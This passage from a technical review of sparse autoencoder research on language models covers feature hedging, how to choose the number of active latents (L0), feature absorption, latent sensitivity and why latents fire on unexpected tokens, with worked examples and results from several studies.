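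The theorem also doesn't fully match the experiments. Strengths are always positive, so the slope above favours positive mixing for any two features that sometimes occur together, whether or not they are correlated. But in the five-feature model, uncorrelated features didn't mix and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The paper says the direction reverses for negatively correlated features, but this doesn't follow from the formula. The mismatch is probably because the theorem leaves out the fixed offset $b_{\text{dec}}$, which real SAEs have. Earlier experiments on SAEs with too few latents suggest what the offset does.

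### Feature hedging in SAEs with too few latents

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with fewer latents than there are features. They found that such an SAE lowers its error by mixing parts of several correlated features into one latent, which they called feature hedging. The mixing at low L0 is another form of hedging, where the second feature has a latent that often can't fire, rather than no latent at all.

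The simplest SAE tested had a single latent for two features, each of strength 1. The first feature was active on 25% of inputs, and the experiment varied how often the second was active with it.

| Relation between the features | How often the second occurs with the first | How often it occurs without the first | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first feature only |
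| Second occurs only with the first | 20% | never | The first plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | The first plus some of the second, unless the L1 penalty was strong |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second |

The offset explains the signs. The SAE adds it to every reconstruction, so it can supply the amount of the second feature that is typical when the first is absent. The latent then only has to correct for how that amount changes when the first feature is present. For independent features there is no change, and Chanin and colleagues found that the offset contained the second feature with a size of 0.2, equal to that feature's frequency. For negatively correlated features the change is negative, and so is the second feature's component in the latent. The same reasoning would account for the pattern in the five-feature model.

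Making the L1 penalty a hundred times stronger removed the mixing in the positively correlated case. There, the mixed latent also fires when the second feature occurs without the first, which increases the penalty. If the correlation is weak enough, this increase exceeds the reduction from mixing. A stronger penalty didn't help when the second feature occurred only with the first or when the mixed-in component was negative, because mixing causes no extra firings in either case.

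With a second latent, so that each feature had its own, and the weak penalty, the SAE learned both features correctly, whether their correlation was positive or negative. Features in a hierarchy are the exception, because a second latent causes another fault, feature absorption, in which the general latent stops firing wherever the specific one fires.

### Looking for hedging in language models

No one has a list of a language model's true features, so Chanin and colleagues had to detect hedging indirectly. They added 64 new latents to a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2b and trained it further. They also trained a copy on the same text without adding latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that a new latent now represented, the old latent should lose that part. They measured how far the old latents' decoder directions had moved along those of the new latents, and subtracted the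 movement along random directions.

By this measure, hedging was far worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It declined in larger ones but hadn't disappeared at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one case they added a single latent, which learned to fire on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction was the one for "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

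L0 had little effect on hedging in these tests. Very low values produced somewhat more of it in BatchTopK SAEs, but dictionary size mattered much more. The test adds latents to the SAE without letting more of them fire, so it could miss mixing caused by the limit on firing. The result therefore may not count against the later paper.

A different check in *HiPACE* (2026) doesn't settle the matter either. It compares the encoder and decoder directions of individual latents in an SAE for Pythia-160m and finds a median cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The paper concludes that hedging didn't cause an unexpected result. But hedging tilts both directions in roughly the same way. The tilted latent in the two-feature example uses the same direction for its encoder and decoder, so its cosine similarity would be 1 even though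 it is 32 degrees off.

### When too many latents may fire

An SAE that may fire more latents than there are active features has the opposite problem, because several different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly. In the two-feature example, if both latents may fire on every input, the first could point along the first feature minus a fifth of the second, and the second along the second feature minus a fifth of the first. Adding about 1.04 times the first direction to 0.21 times the second would then perfectly reconstruct an input with only the first feature, because the unwanted parts cancel.

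The encoder can compute these values for any combination of the two features, so this dictionary, like the correct one, has no error. But neither latent represents a feature, and both fire whenever either feature is present. If only one latent could fire on inputs with one feature, the cancellation would fail and the correct dictionary would have the lower error. Some sparsity is therefore needed to identify the features.

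Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 that is too high is easier to correct than one that is too low, because reconstruction error doesn't then actively favour the wrong dictionary. They tested this in the 50-feature model by changing L0 during training. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and fell to the correct value of 11 learned the correct features. Another, whose L0 rose from 2 to 11, still had many wrong latents at the end of training.

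JumpReLU was less sensitive to the setting, and a wide range of penalty strengths led to an L0 close to 11. At least in synthetic data, it can reach roughly the right L0 without anyone specifying it in advance.

### Using the decoder to find the right L0

For a language model the true L0 is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that needs only the trained SAE. If many latents have picked up a piece of the same feature, their directions should be more alike than they would otherwise be. The measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

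$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

Here $m$ is the number of latents and $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. A short proof supports the idea. If the true features are at right angles and two latents contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of some further feature, the latents' directions have a cosine similarity of $\gamma_i\gamma_j$ instead of zero. For example, if both amounts are 0.3, the similarity is 0.09.

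In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed at about 11 when the researchers squeezed the features into 40 dimensions, so that they overlapped. With an SAE of only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The best L0 thus depends on the size of the dictionary. With so few latents, the SAE mixed features even at 7.6, so a minimum in $c_{\text{dec}}$ can mark the best available L0 even when the latents are wrong.

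The measure also assumes that a correct dictionary has directions nearly at right angles to each other, but a language model may store related concepts in similar directions, and a faithful SAE should reproduce that. It also averages over all pairs of latents, about 537 million in a dictionary of 32,768. Even random directions in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017, so mixing among a few hundred latents would barely change the average.

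### The sweeps on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many values of L0, on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. For each SAE, they calculated $c_{\text{dec}}$ and ran more than 100 sparse probing tasks. Sparse probing tests whether a probe can detect a labelled concept from the values of a few latents. They scored the probes by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

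For Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum, as in the synthetic data. For Gemma, it was nearly flat over a long range of L0, with the minimum somewhere in that range, and rose steeply at lower L0. In both models, the bend just before the steep rise came at an L0 of around 200, where probing scores also peaked.

A sweep on layer 12 of Gemma tested JumpReLU SAEs as well as BatchTopK ones. $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Both designs did poorly on probing tasks at low L0. At high L0, JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK, and its $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose less.

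The agreement between the two measures is the best evidence that the synthetic results also apply to language models, since $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses no labels and probing doesn't measure how similar the directions are. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the probes at layer 12 could use 16 latents at once, and a combination of 16 mixed latents can detect a concept that none of them represents alone. The differences in F1 score are also modest, with most scores between about 0.78 and 0.84.

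Probing scores also depend on factors other than L0, so a low score can have causes that changing L0 wouldn't fix. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) changes the encoder to rank latents by the angle between the activation and each latent's direction, regardless of the activation's length. In its main comparison, the average score for probing with a single latent rose from 0.667 to 0.808, with no change in reconstruction. The new encoder also did better in tests at equal L0.

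### Are most public SAEs too sparse?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined the public SAEs listed on both Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and SAELens, a software library. Most of those with a recorded L0 had one below 100. Since their results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b suggest an L0 of 200 to 250, they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. If so, people who use these SAEs are often looking at mixed latents.

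The comparison is loose because the survey pools SAEs for different models and layers, and the best L0 probably differs between them, as it did between dictionary sizes in the synthetic data. The researchers ran their sweeps on three layers of one model and one layer of another. They found that an L0 of 10 is clearly bad for Gemma, but their results don't show whether 80 is too low for a smaller dictionary or a different model.

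The flat stretch in the Gemma curve also makes the right L0 harder to identify. In the synthetic data it was at the minimum of $c_{\text{dec}}$, but for layer 5 of Gemma the researchers read it off at the bend. Probing supports that choice, but $c_{\text{dec}}$ alone would leave quite a wide range of values plausible. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is plainly wrong, especially one that is too low. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise $c_{\text{dec}}$, which worked well on synthetic data but took a great deal of tuning on language models.

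There may be no single right L0. The researchers projected Gemma's layer 12 activations onto the decoder directions of SAEs with different L0s. If latents contain stray pieces of many features, unrelated text should produce moderate positive and negative projections, which widen the distribution around zero. The spread around zero was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and narrow at 200. It was even narrower at 750, but there was also a separate hump of large positive projections.

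They think 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. BatchTopK uses a single threshold, so a value low enough to detect a faint feature will also let interference activate the latent for a strong one. JumpReLU's separate thresholds may be why it degraded less at high L0. If this is right, even the correct L0 is a compromise at which some latents will fire too often and others too rarely.

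The measure also covers only the decoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a decoder direction can be correct while its latent almost never fires, because the encoder determines which latents fire and keeps activating others instead. A dictionary could therefore have an excellent $c_{\text{dec}}$ even if its latents often fail to fire when they should.

### Independent evidence

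The most direct outside support comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that if activations are sums of at most $K$ features, an SAE with limit $K$ and close to the lowest possible error will approximately recover the most common features, even if its dictionary is too small for all of them. The theorem requires the limit to match $K$ exactly. Their simulations, with eight active features per input, suggest that the choice of limit is important but allows some flexibility.

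They then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In mid-sized SAEs, the latent that best matched "starts with the letter a" missed many such texts, but in the largest SAEs a latent again caught nearly all of them. The dip in mid-sized SAEs disappeared when the researchers let as many latents fire in the smaller SAEs as in the largest. Too strict a limit on how many latents could fire had apparently caused the dip, which fits the argument of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

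They also found that, among latents for beginnings such as "ap" and "ad", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one with 131,072. But the larger SAE could fire 128 latents per text instead of 64, so the drop could be due to either the larger number of latents or the higher limit on how many may fire.

Peng and colleagues predict that Anthropic's large SAEs for its Claude 3 Sonnet model are too sparse. In one of these SAEs, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge has a similar direction to the latents for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. According to their theory, each of these latents has absorbed part of a general San Francisco feature that should have its own latent. The prediction is untested, and the model itself might store these places in similar directions. Peng and colleagues also haven't yet tested their theory on the residual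 stream of a language model, where most SAEs operate.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with L0 values from about 50 to 820. They asked whether the SAEs whose latents were easiest to describe were also the best for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that low L0 is one reason steering with SAEs often disappoints, because a mixed latent pushes the model toward several concepts at once.

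The two rankings agreed best at an L0 of about 50, with a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.18 at an L0 of 160 and −0.22 at 520. These results don't straightforwardly support the idea that an L0 of 50 ruins the latents, because one might then expect the descriptions to be least useful there. However, each figure comes from only 15 SAEs, and only the one for an L0 of 50 is clearly distinguishable from chance. Two rankings can also agree when every SAE is poor, so this doesn't test whether the latents match features.

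The best L0 can also depend on the task. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses small SAEs with 128 latents to help estimate causal effects from data that include text. Firing fewer latents generally made the estimates more accurate, while firing more made the confidence intervals more reliable. An L0 can do well on a task like this for reasons unrelated to whether each latent represents one feature, so good results are weak evidence that the L0 is correct.

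## Why do latents stay silent on tokens they should mark?

A limit on active latents is only one cause of missed firings. A second cause is that some properties of a word always occur together. The word "short", for example, always starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on such pairs can produce a latent for "starts with S" that stays silent on "short", while the latent for "short" carries the information about the letter. The paper named this fault feature absorption. The general feature is called the parent and the specific one the child.

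Hedging mixes features to lower reconstruction error. Absorption can happen even when reconstruction error is already zero, because it lowers L0 or the L1 penalty. An SAE with absorption therefore looks better on a sparsity-reconstruction curve than one without it.

### How merging two features saves sparsity

Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. If we ignore everything else about the token, the activation at "short" is $p + c$. Two separate latents would each fire at 1, for an L0 of 2 and an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent with the unit direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ could reconstruct the activation perfectly by firing at $\sqrt{2}$, for an L0 of 1 and an L1 penalty of about 1.41.

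The SAE still needs a latent for "starts with S", because many S-words have no latent of their own. To keep that latent off on "short", the encoder takes the activation's dot product with $p - c$ instead of $p$, which gives 1 on "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The latent's decoder direction is still exactly $p$, so inspecting it wouldn't reveal the exception.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss falls steadily on the way from no absorption to full absorption. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the amount. The parent's latent reads along $p - \delta c$ and writes along $p$, while the child's latent reads along $c$ and writes along $c + \delta p$. On an input with both features, the reconstruction is

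$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c,$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$. The two latents' values add up to $2 - \delta$, so the expected L1 cost is

$$P(\text{both})\,(2-\delta) + P(\text{parent only}).$$

If the child ever occurs, more absorption means a lower loss.

(The proof lets the child's direction grow longer than 1, so the cost with both features present falls to 1 instead of 1.41. With the length fixed at 1, that cost is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls all the way from 2 to 1.41.)

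### The four-feature experiment

Chanin and colleagues tested whether training produces this solution by making synthetic activations from four features at right angles to one another, each of strength 1. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. An SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all four features when they occurred independently.

The researchers then let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was present, still on 5% of inputs. The latent for feature 0 kept the right direction but did not fire when feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 pointed along a mix of the two features' directions. Since a fifth of feature 0's occurrences included feature 1, feature 0's latent had 80% recall and 100% precision. The latents for the two independent features remained correct.

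*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post about these experiments, gives sample values for several variations.

| Variation | Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child occurs only with parent | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Child occurs only with parent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Parent's strength varies | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| Parent's strength varies | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1.37 |
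| Child sometimes occurs alone, weaker penalty | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| Child sometimes occurs alone, weaker penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Child sometimes occurs alone, stronger penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Child sometimes occurs alone, stronger penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

When the parent feature's strength varied, its latent sometimes fired weakly alongside the child's. A merged latent supplies the two features in a fixed ratio, so the parent's latent makes up any shortfall. The post calls this partial absorption. A latent that fires at 0.20 instead of about 1 still counts as active, but a threshold set for its usual values would exclude it.

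In the last four rows, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. With the weaker penalty, the parent's latent still fired on inputs with both features, but less strongly. With a penalty four times as strong, it did not fire on them. This added some reconstruction error, because when the child occurred alone, the merged latent fired at 0.70 and added some of the absent parent to the reconstruction. Under the stronger penalty, the reduction in the sparsity penalty outweighed this error.

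Absorption can occur without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues also found it in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features and limited to an average of 2 active latents per input. Their stated frequencies imply an average of 2.14 active features per input, slightly over the limit. Merging the parent and child lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether BatchTopK would also absorb features if its limit were slightly higher.

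### The word "short" in Gemma

Spelling is a convenient test on a real language model because everyone agrees which words start with S. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples followed by an unfinished line such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the activation at the word "dog". For each letter, they trained a probe on these activations and picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

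A Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent (6510) that looked like a fairly good detector of words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81. But it was silent on "short", even though a probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it.

Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short" such as "SHORT", was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does. It therefore contributed roughly the usual amount of the "starts with S" direction.

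To test whether the model used this contribution, the researchers set each active latent to zero in turn, a procedure called ablation. They measured the model's score for the letter S minus its average score for the other 25 letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and ablated only the remainder, there was no significant effect, so the latent's effect came from its small component along the probe's direction.

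Relabelling latent 6510 "starts with S, except 'short'" would describe the SAE better, but not the model. When Gemma names the first letter of "short", the answer depends on the same direction as for other S-words. The exception comes from how the SAE divides up the activation. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) offers some support for the new label, because it defines a concept as a set of inputs. Under that definition, whatever makes a latent fire is a concept, even if people have no word for it.

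The missing cases also matter when latents are used to change the model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma name a wrong first letter by turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on another letter's latent. This often worked in the best SAEs for layers 7 to 9, but it worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would explain the failures, since turning off a latent that is already silent does nothing.

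### How L0 shifts the errors

Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs tended to have high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. No SAE matched the probes' F1 scores.

Absorption causes some of the low recall, and some of the rest occurs because features are too weak to activate their latents. At high L0, interference can activate more latents.

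The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Both ranges are well below the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later favoured for Gemma, but the two results come from different SAEs and different tasks. The best L0 also varied by letter, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest available. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring a single best L0 from the averages.

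In synthetic data the true features are known, so wrong labels can't explain the errors. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found the same trade-off between precision and recall as L0 changed. The best SAE design reached an F1 score of only about 0.88, while probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged an F1 score of 0.974, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97.

The missing information is often still available from other latents. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structure. For helices, a common structural element, a probe on the raw activations scored 0.85 and the best single latent scored 0.73. For strands, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. But in the same part of the model, a probe on all the latents together recovered about 97% of the raw probe's F1 score, so the SAE had kept nearly all the information,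 though not in a single latent.

### Counting absorbed tokens

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first find the main latent or latents for a letter. They then look for tokens on which all of these are silent but the probe is correct. On each such token, they estimate how much ablating each active latent would affect the model's answer. They count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions:

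- Its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.
- Its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens the probe correctly identifies}}.$$

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 S-words and the main latent fires on 850 of them. If a single other latent takes over on 60 of the remaining 150, the absorption rate is 6%. The cause of the other 90 misses is unproven.

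Chanin and colleagues compared Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and found higher absorption rates in the wider SAEs and at lower L0. The rates varied widely between letters but had no obvious pattern across layers. Every SAE they tested had some absorption, including those for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports absorption rates for two other models, using a later benchmark based on the same first-letter task. In this benchmark, absorption is "full" when the main latents are below a threshold and another latent supplies a substantial part of the letter's representation. The mean score also includes cases where the main latents fire but supply too little of it.

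| SAE | Full absorption | Mean absorption |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK for GPT-2 small, 24,576 latents, L0 of 120 | 21.4% | 25.3% |
| ReLU for Mistral-7B | 17.0% | 66.1% |

The gap for Mistral-7B suggests how much can be missed by counting only completely silent latents. The original absorption rate ignores main latents that fire weakly. It also misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature, since none may have a clear lead. Chanin and colleagues therefore think it probably underestimates absorption.

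The ablation test for absorption doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has copied the word's first letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so ablating latents at the word itself has little effect on that answer. Absorption may continue in later layers, but this test can't detect it.

### Splitting without absorption

A general latent in a small SAE often becomes several specific latents in a larger one, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found that latent 7112 fires on words starting with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on words starting with a capital "L". Each is easy to describe, and although neither detects all L-words, the two together do, so someone who wants a general detector can check whether either fires.

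With absorption, the general latent seems to cover all L-words but has exceptions that are hard to predict. For example, a latent for "lion" might encode the letter as well as the animal. Its label would not show this, and a complete detector for L would need to include all such latents. Requiring more latents to fire at once can't recover the missed words because, in the framework of Zhang and colleagues, adding a latent to the requirement can only shrink the set of inputs that pass.

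Chanin and colleagues distinguish splitting from absorption by giving a probe one latent, then two, and so on. For L, adding the second latent raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. They treat an increase above 0.03 as a sign of splitting and include the extra latent among the main ones, so its tokens don't count as absorbed.

If a latent for words starting with "sn" added only 0.02 to the F1 score, the test would leave it out of the main latents and could count its words as absorbed. Counting it as splitting would be more reasonable, because its label would make clear that its words start with S.

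Too much splitting can also be a problem. Dalili and Mahdavi tested TopK SAEs on synthetic features that each needed 16 dimensions. At an L0 of 64, about 32 latents supplied 90% of a feature's contribution. At an L0 of 32, it took about 647, and the reconstruction was worse. For features with four dimensions, the number stayed near 8. A concept split into two latents is easy to work with, but one spread over hundreds would be very hard to recognise.

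### Latents that miss text like their own examples

The first-letter test needs a concept chosen in advance and a probe for it, and most latents have neither. Their labels aren't a reliable standard, because a missed firing could mean that the label is too broad. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) avoids labels and defines a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on new text resembling the text it already fires on.

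The sensitivity test for each latent started with 15 short passages on which it fired, ten of them from its strongest firings. GPT-4.1-mini received these passages with the active tokens marked and wrote about ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which the latent fired. For example, a latent whose examples all mention watermelons should fire on new sentences about watermelons.

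A low score could mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations, so annotators compared passages with a latent's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. Of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their latent, they judged 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% for real examples. Poor imitations therefore don't explain most of the failures. But passages that look alike to a person can still differ in ways that affect the language model, so the check doesn't prove that the SAE caused every failure.

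Tian and colleagues studied a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Among 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages that they apparently should have marked, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. Most easily described latents were thus fairly reliable, but eight had a sensitivity of zero. For three of these eight, the cause may have been that the passages began with the target word, so the model had no context for it.

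Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity. Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents had average sensitivities of 0.92 to 0.94, and those with a million had averages of 0.85 to 0.87, so the share of missed passages roughly doubled. At a fixed size, SAEs with a higher L0 had slightly higher sensitivity. Both trends remained after the researchers adjusted for how often latents fire. Sensitivity also declined with size among smaller SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

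These averages cover only latents that had at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens and that activated on at least 90% of their shortened examples. These two filters removed 51% of the sampled latents at the smallest Gemma Scope size and 79% at the largest, so the results are weak evidence about rare latents or ones that depend on long contexts. The decline with size persisted when the researchers changed the 90% cutoff.

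Absorption would produce the same trends, since a wider SAE has more specific latents to take over from general ones, and using one latent instead of two matters more at a lower L0. But sensitivity doesn't show why a latent failed to fire, and absorption can easily go undetected. Latent 6510 never fires on "short", so its examples would contain other S-words. GPT-4.1-mini might then write ten new passages without using "short", and the latent could score 100% despite the exception.

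### Absorption beyond spelling

Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether absorption also affects concepts with more meaning than first letters, which are an unusual kind of concept. They studied ten families of concepts in GPT-2 small, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals, using ordinary text instead of spelling prompts. Mean absorption was between 46% and 55% for three SAE designs, about twice the first-letter figure for BatchTopK.

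Some of this silence may come from a different kind of splitting. If weekdays and months lie on circles, an SAE needs several latents for them even without any pressure to merge parent and child features. Dalili and Mahdavi favour this explanation. Their alternative design gives each unit several directions, and it roughly halved absorption for these families. The result is good evidence that single latents detect such families poorly, but weaker evidence that the saving from merging features is the reason.

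Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for absorption in SAEs trained on vision models. They linked latents into parent-child pairs, such as "tennis" and "tennis racket", based on how often one fires when the other does. This method tends to leave out pairs in which the parent has gone completely silent. Even among the remaining pairs in an ordinary TopK SAE, stronger child activations tended to go with weaker parent activations, much as in the toy experiment where the parent's latent fired at only 0.20.

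The researchers call this soft absorption. It persisted in designs that reduced complete absorption. But a weakly active parent latent isn't always an error. In one of their examples, the model may reasonably be more confident that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* tests something similar in language by adding adjectives to a noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on "shovel" should stay active when "yellow" comes before it. The researchers built 200 sequences with up to five adjectives each and compared the latents active at the noun. The active set changed far more than expected from human judgements of the change in meaning. Absorption isn't the only possible explanation, because the adjective also changes the model's activation at the noun, and in a TopK SAE that always has exactly k active latents, any newly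 active latent must replace another.

*HiPACE* uses "absorption" for almost the opposite effect, in which a shared latent for "fruit" replaces the separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. It calculates when this pays off. Suppose $k$ kinds of fruit are present at once, each active latent costs $\lambda$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of what distinguishes one kind from the others. Separate latents cost $\lambda k$, while the shared latent costs $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$, so sharing is cheaper when

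$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

When only one kind of fruit is present, the loss is lowest if a single latent for that fruit fires. In this model, that latent's direction already includes the general fruit direction, so no separate "fruit" latent fires. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

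## Why do latents fire on tokens their label does not predict?

Unexpected firings have four main causes, and only some are faults of the SAE, so it helps to have a test for each. Absorption causes the opposite problem, in which a latent fails to fire on a token its label predicts.

| Cause | Invented example, for a latent labelled "bridges" | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong or too narrow | The latent responds to all transport links, so it fires on "tunnel" | Write a better label and check it on new text |
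| The latent mixes several features | It contains some of "San Francisco", so it fires on "Alcatraz" | Vary one concept while holding the other fixed |
| The latent tracks a surface cue | It responds to the word "bridge", so it fires on "bridge loan" | Insert the cue without the concept, then express the concept without the cue |
| The model represents the concept at that token | The text describes a bridge without naming it, and the latent fires on "it" | Change the latent's value there and see whether the model's output changes as the label implies |

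More than one cause can apply to the same latent, and the strength of a firing gives a first clue.

### Weak and strong firings

Like the Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues, the apostrophe latent of Cunningham and colleagues fitted its label better at higher values.

A program can check the labels of both latents by looking at characters. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied more abstract latents in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, so they used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to check the labels. It graded about 1,000 firings of each of four latents, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for text that the label cleanly identifies. The strongest firings all fitted their labels well, and the grades fell as the firings got weaker. The researchers had picked latents that were easy to describe, so typical latents may fit their labels less well.

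The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. One for transit infrastructure fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations. A weak activation might mean that the model is less confident that the concept is present, or that the example is marginal. The SAE might separate features imperfectly, or interference inside Claude might activate the latent. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at weak activations. All of these explanations predict that the label will fit worse when the latent fires weakly, so the grades are not evidence for one over another.

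Templeton and colleagues aren't very worried about the weakest firings, because the largest values have the most effect on the model. In the earlier table of country names, 60% of the latent's firings were correct, but they made up 83% of its total activation. Templeton and colleagues also found that setting weak values to zero can improve the fit without adding much reconstruction error.

A contributor to the discussion *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that weak firings matter to anyone tracing a computation. If a latent combines the Golden Gate Bridge with positive sentiment, the bridge explains its strong firings but not its weak ones. The discussion also includes a suggestion to ignore firings below about half of a latent's maximum. This would remove many errors, but it would also remove weak firings that are correct, such as those of a parent latent under partial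 absorption.

Latents can also fire strongly on text their label does not predict. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, examined 100 latents in Google's Gemma 3 12B that seemed to detect reasoning. Their average strength was 558 on reasoning text and 417 on ordinary web text. A few latents with very large values dominate those averages, and the medians, 144 and 26, differ by a larger ratio. Still, many strong firings evidently occurred on text with no reasoning in it.

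Labels written from a latent's strongest activations leave out its weak ones. If a latent fires on one token in 1,000, it fires 10,000 times in ten million tokens. A label based on the top 20 examples then reflects 0.2% of those firings, all from the strongest activations, where the label fits best.

### How often is the label at fault?

The clearest way to find out is to change a latent's label without changing the latent. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten latents at each of four layers in three models. Its system has GPT-5 propose several labels for a latent, write text to test each one, check how strongly the latent fires, and revise the labels. The paper compared the resulting labels with those from Neuronpedia's method, which describes a fixed set of examples in one pass.

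One of their measures, generative accuracy, is how reliably text written to fit a label makes the latent fire. Depending on the model and layer, it was 9% to 75% for the Neuronpedia labels and 23% to 97% for the tested ones. The largest gain was at layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, from 12% to 67%, so most of the failures there were due to the labels. At layer 11 of Qwen3-4B it rose only from 12% to 23%, which leaves open whether the latents were poor or the new labels were still wrong. With ten latents per layer, all these figures are rough. (The Qwen3 units also come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a component's output from its input.)

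The Neuronpedia label for one Qwen3 latent was too broad. It covered English contractions with "n't" in general, but the latent fired on "can't" and not on "won't" or "don't".

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems at two layers in each of three other models. Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini, had a generative accuracy of 16% to 38%. Labels by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 19% to 56%, and those by a model trained for the task reached 27% to 58%. The training rewarded labels whose text made the latent fire, which gave the trained model an advantage on this measure. Even without this training, using a stronger model to write the labels usually helped a lot.

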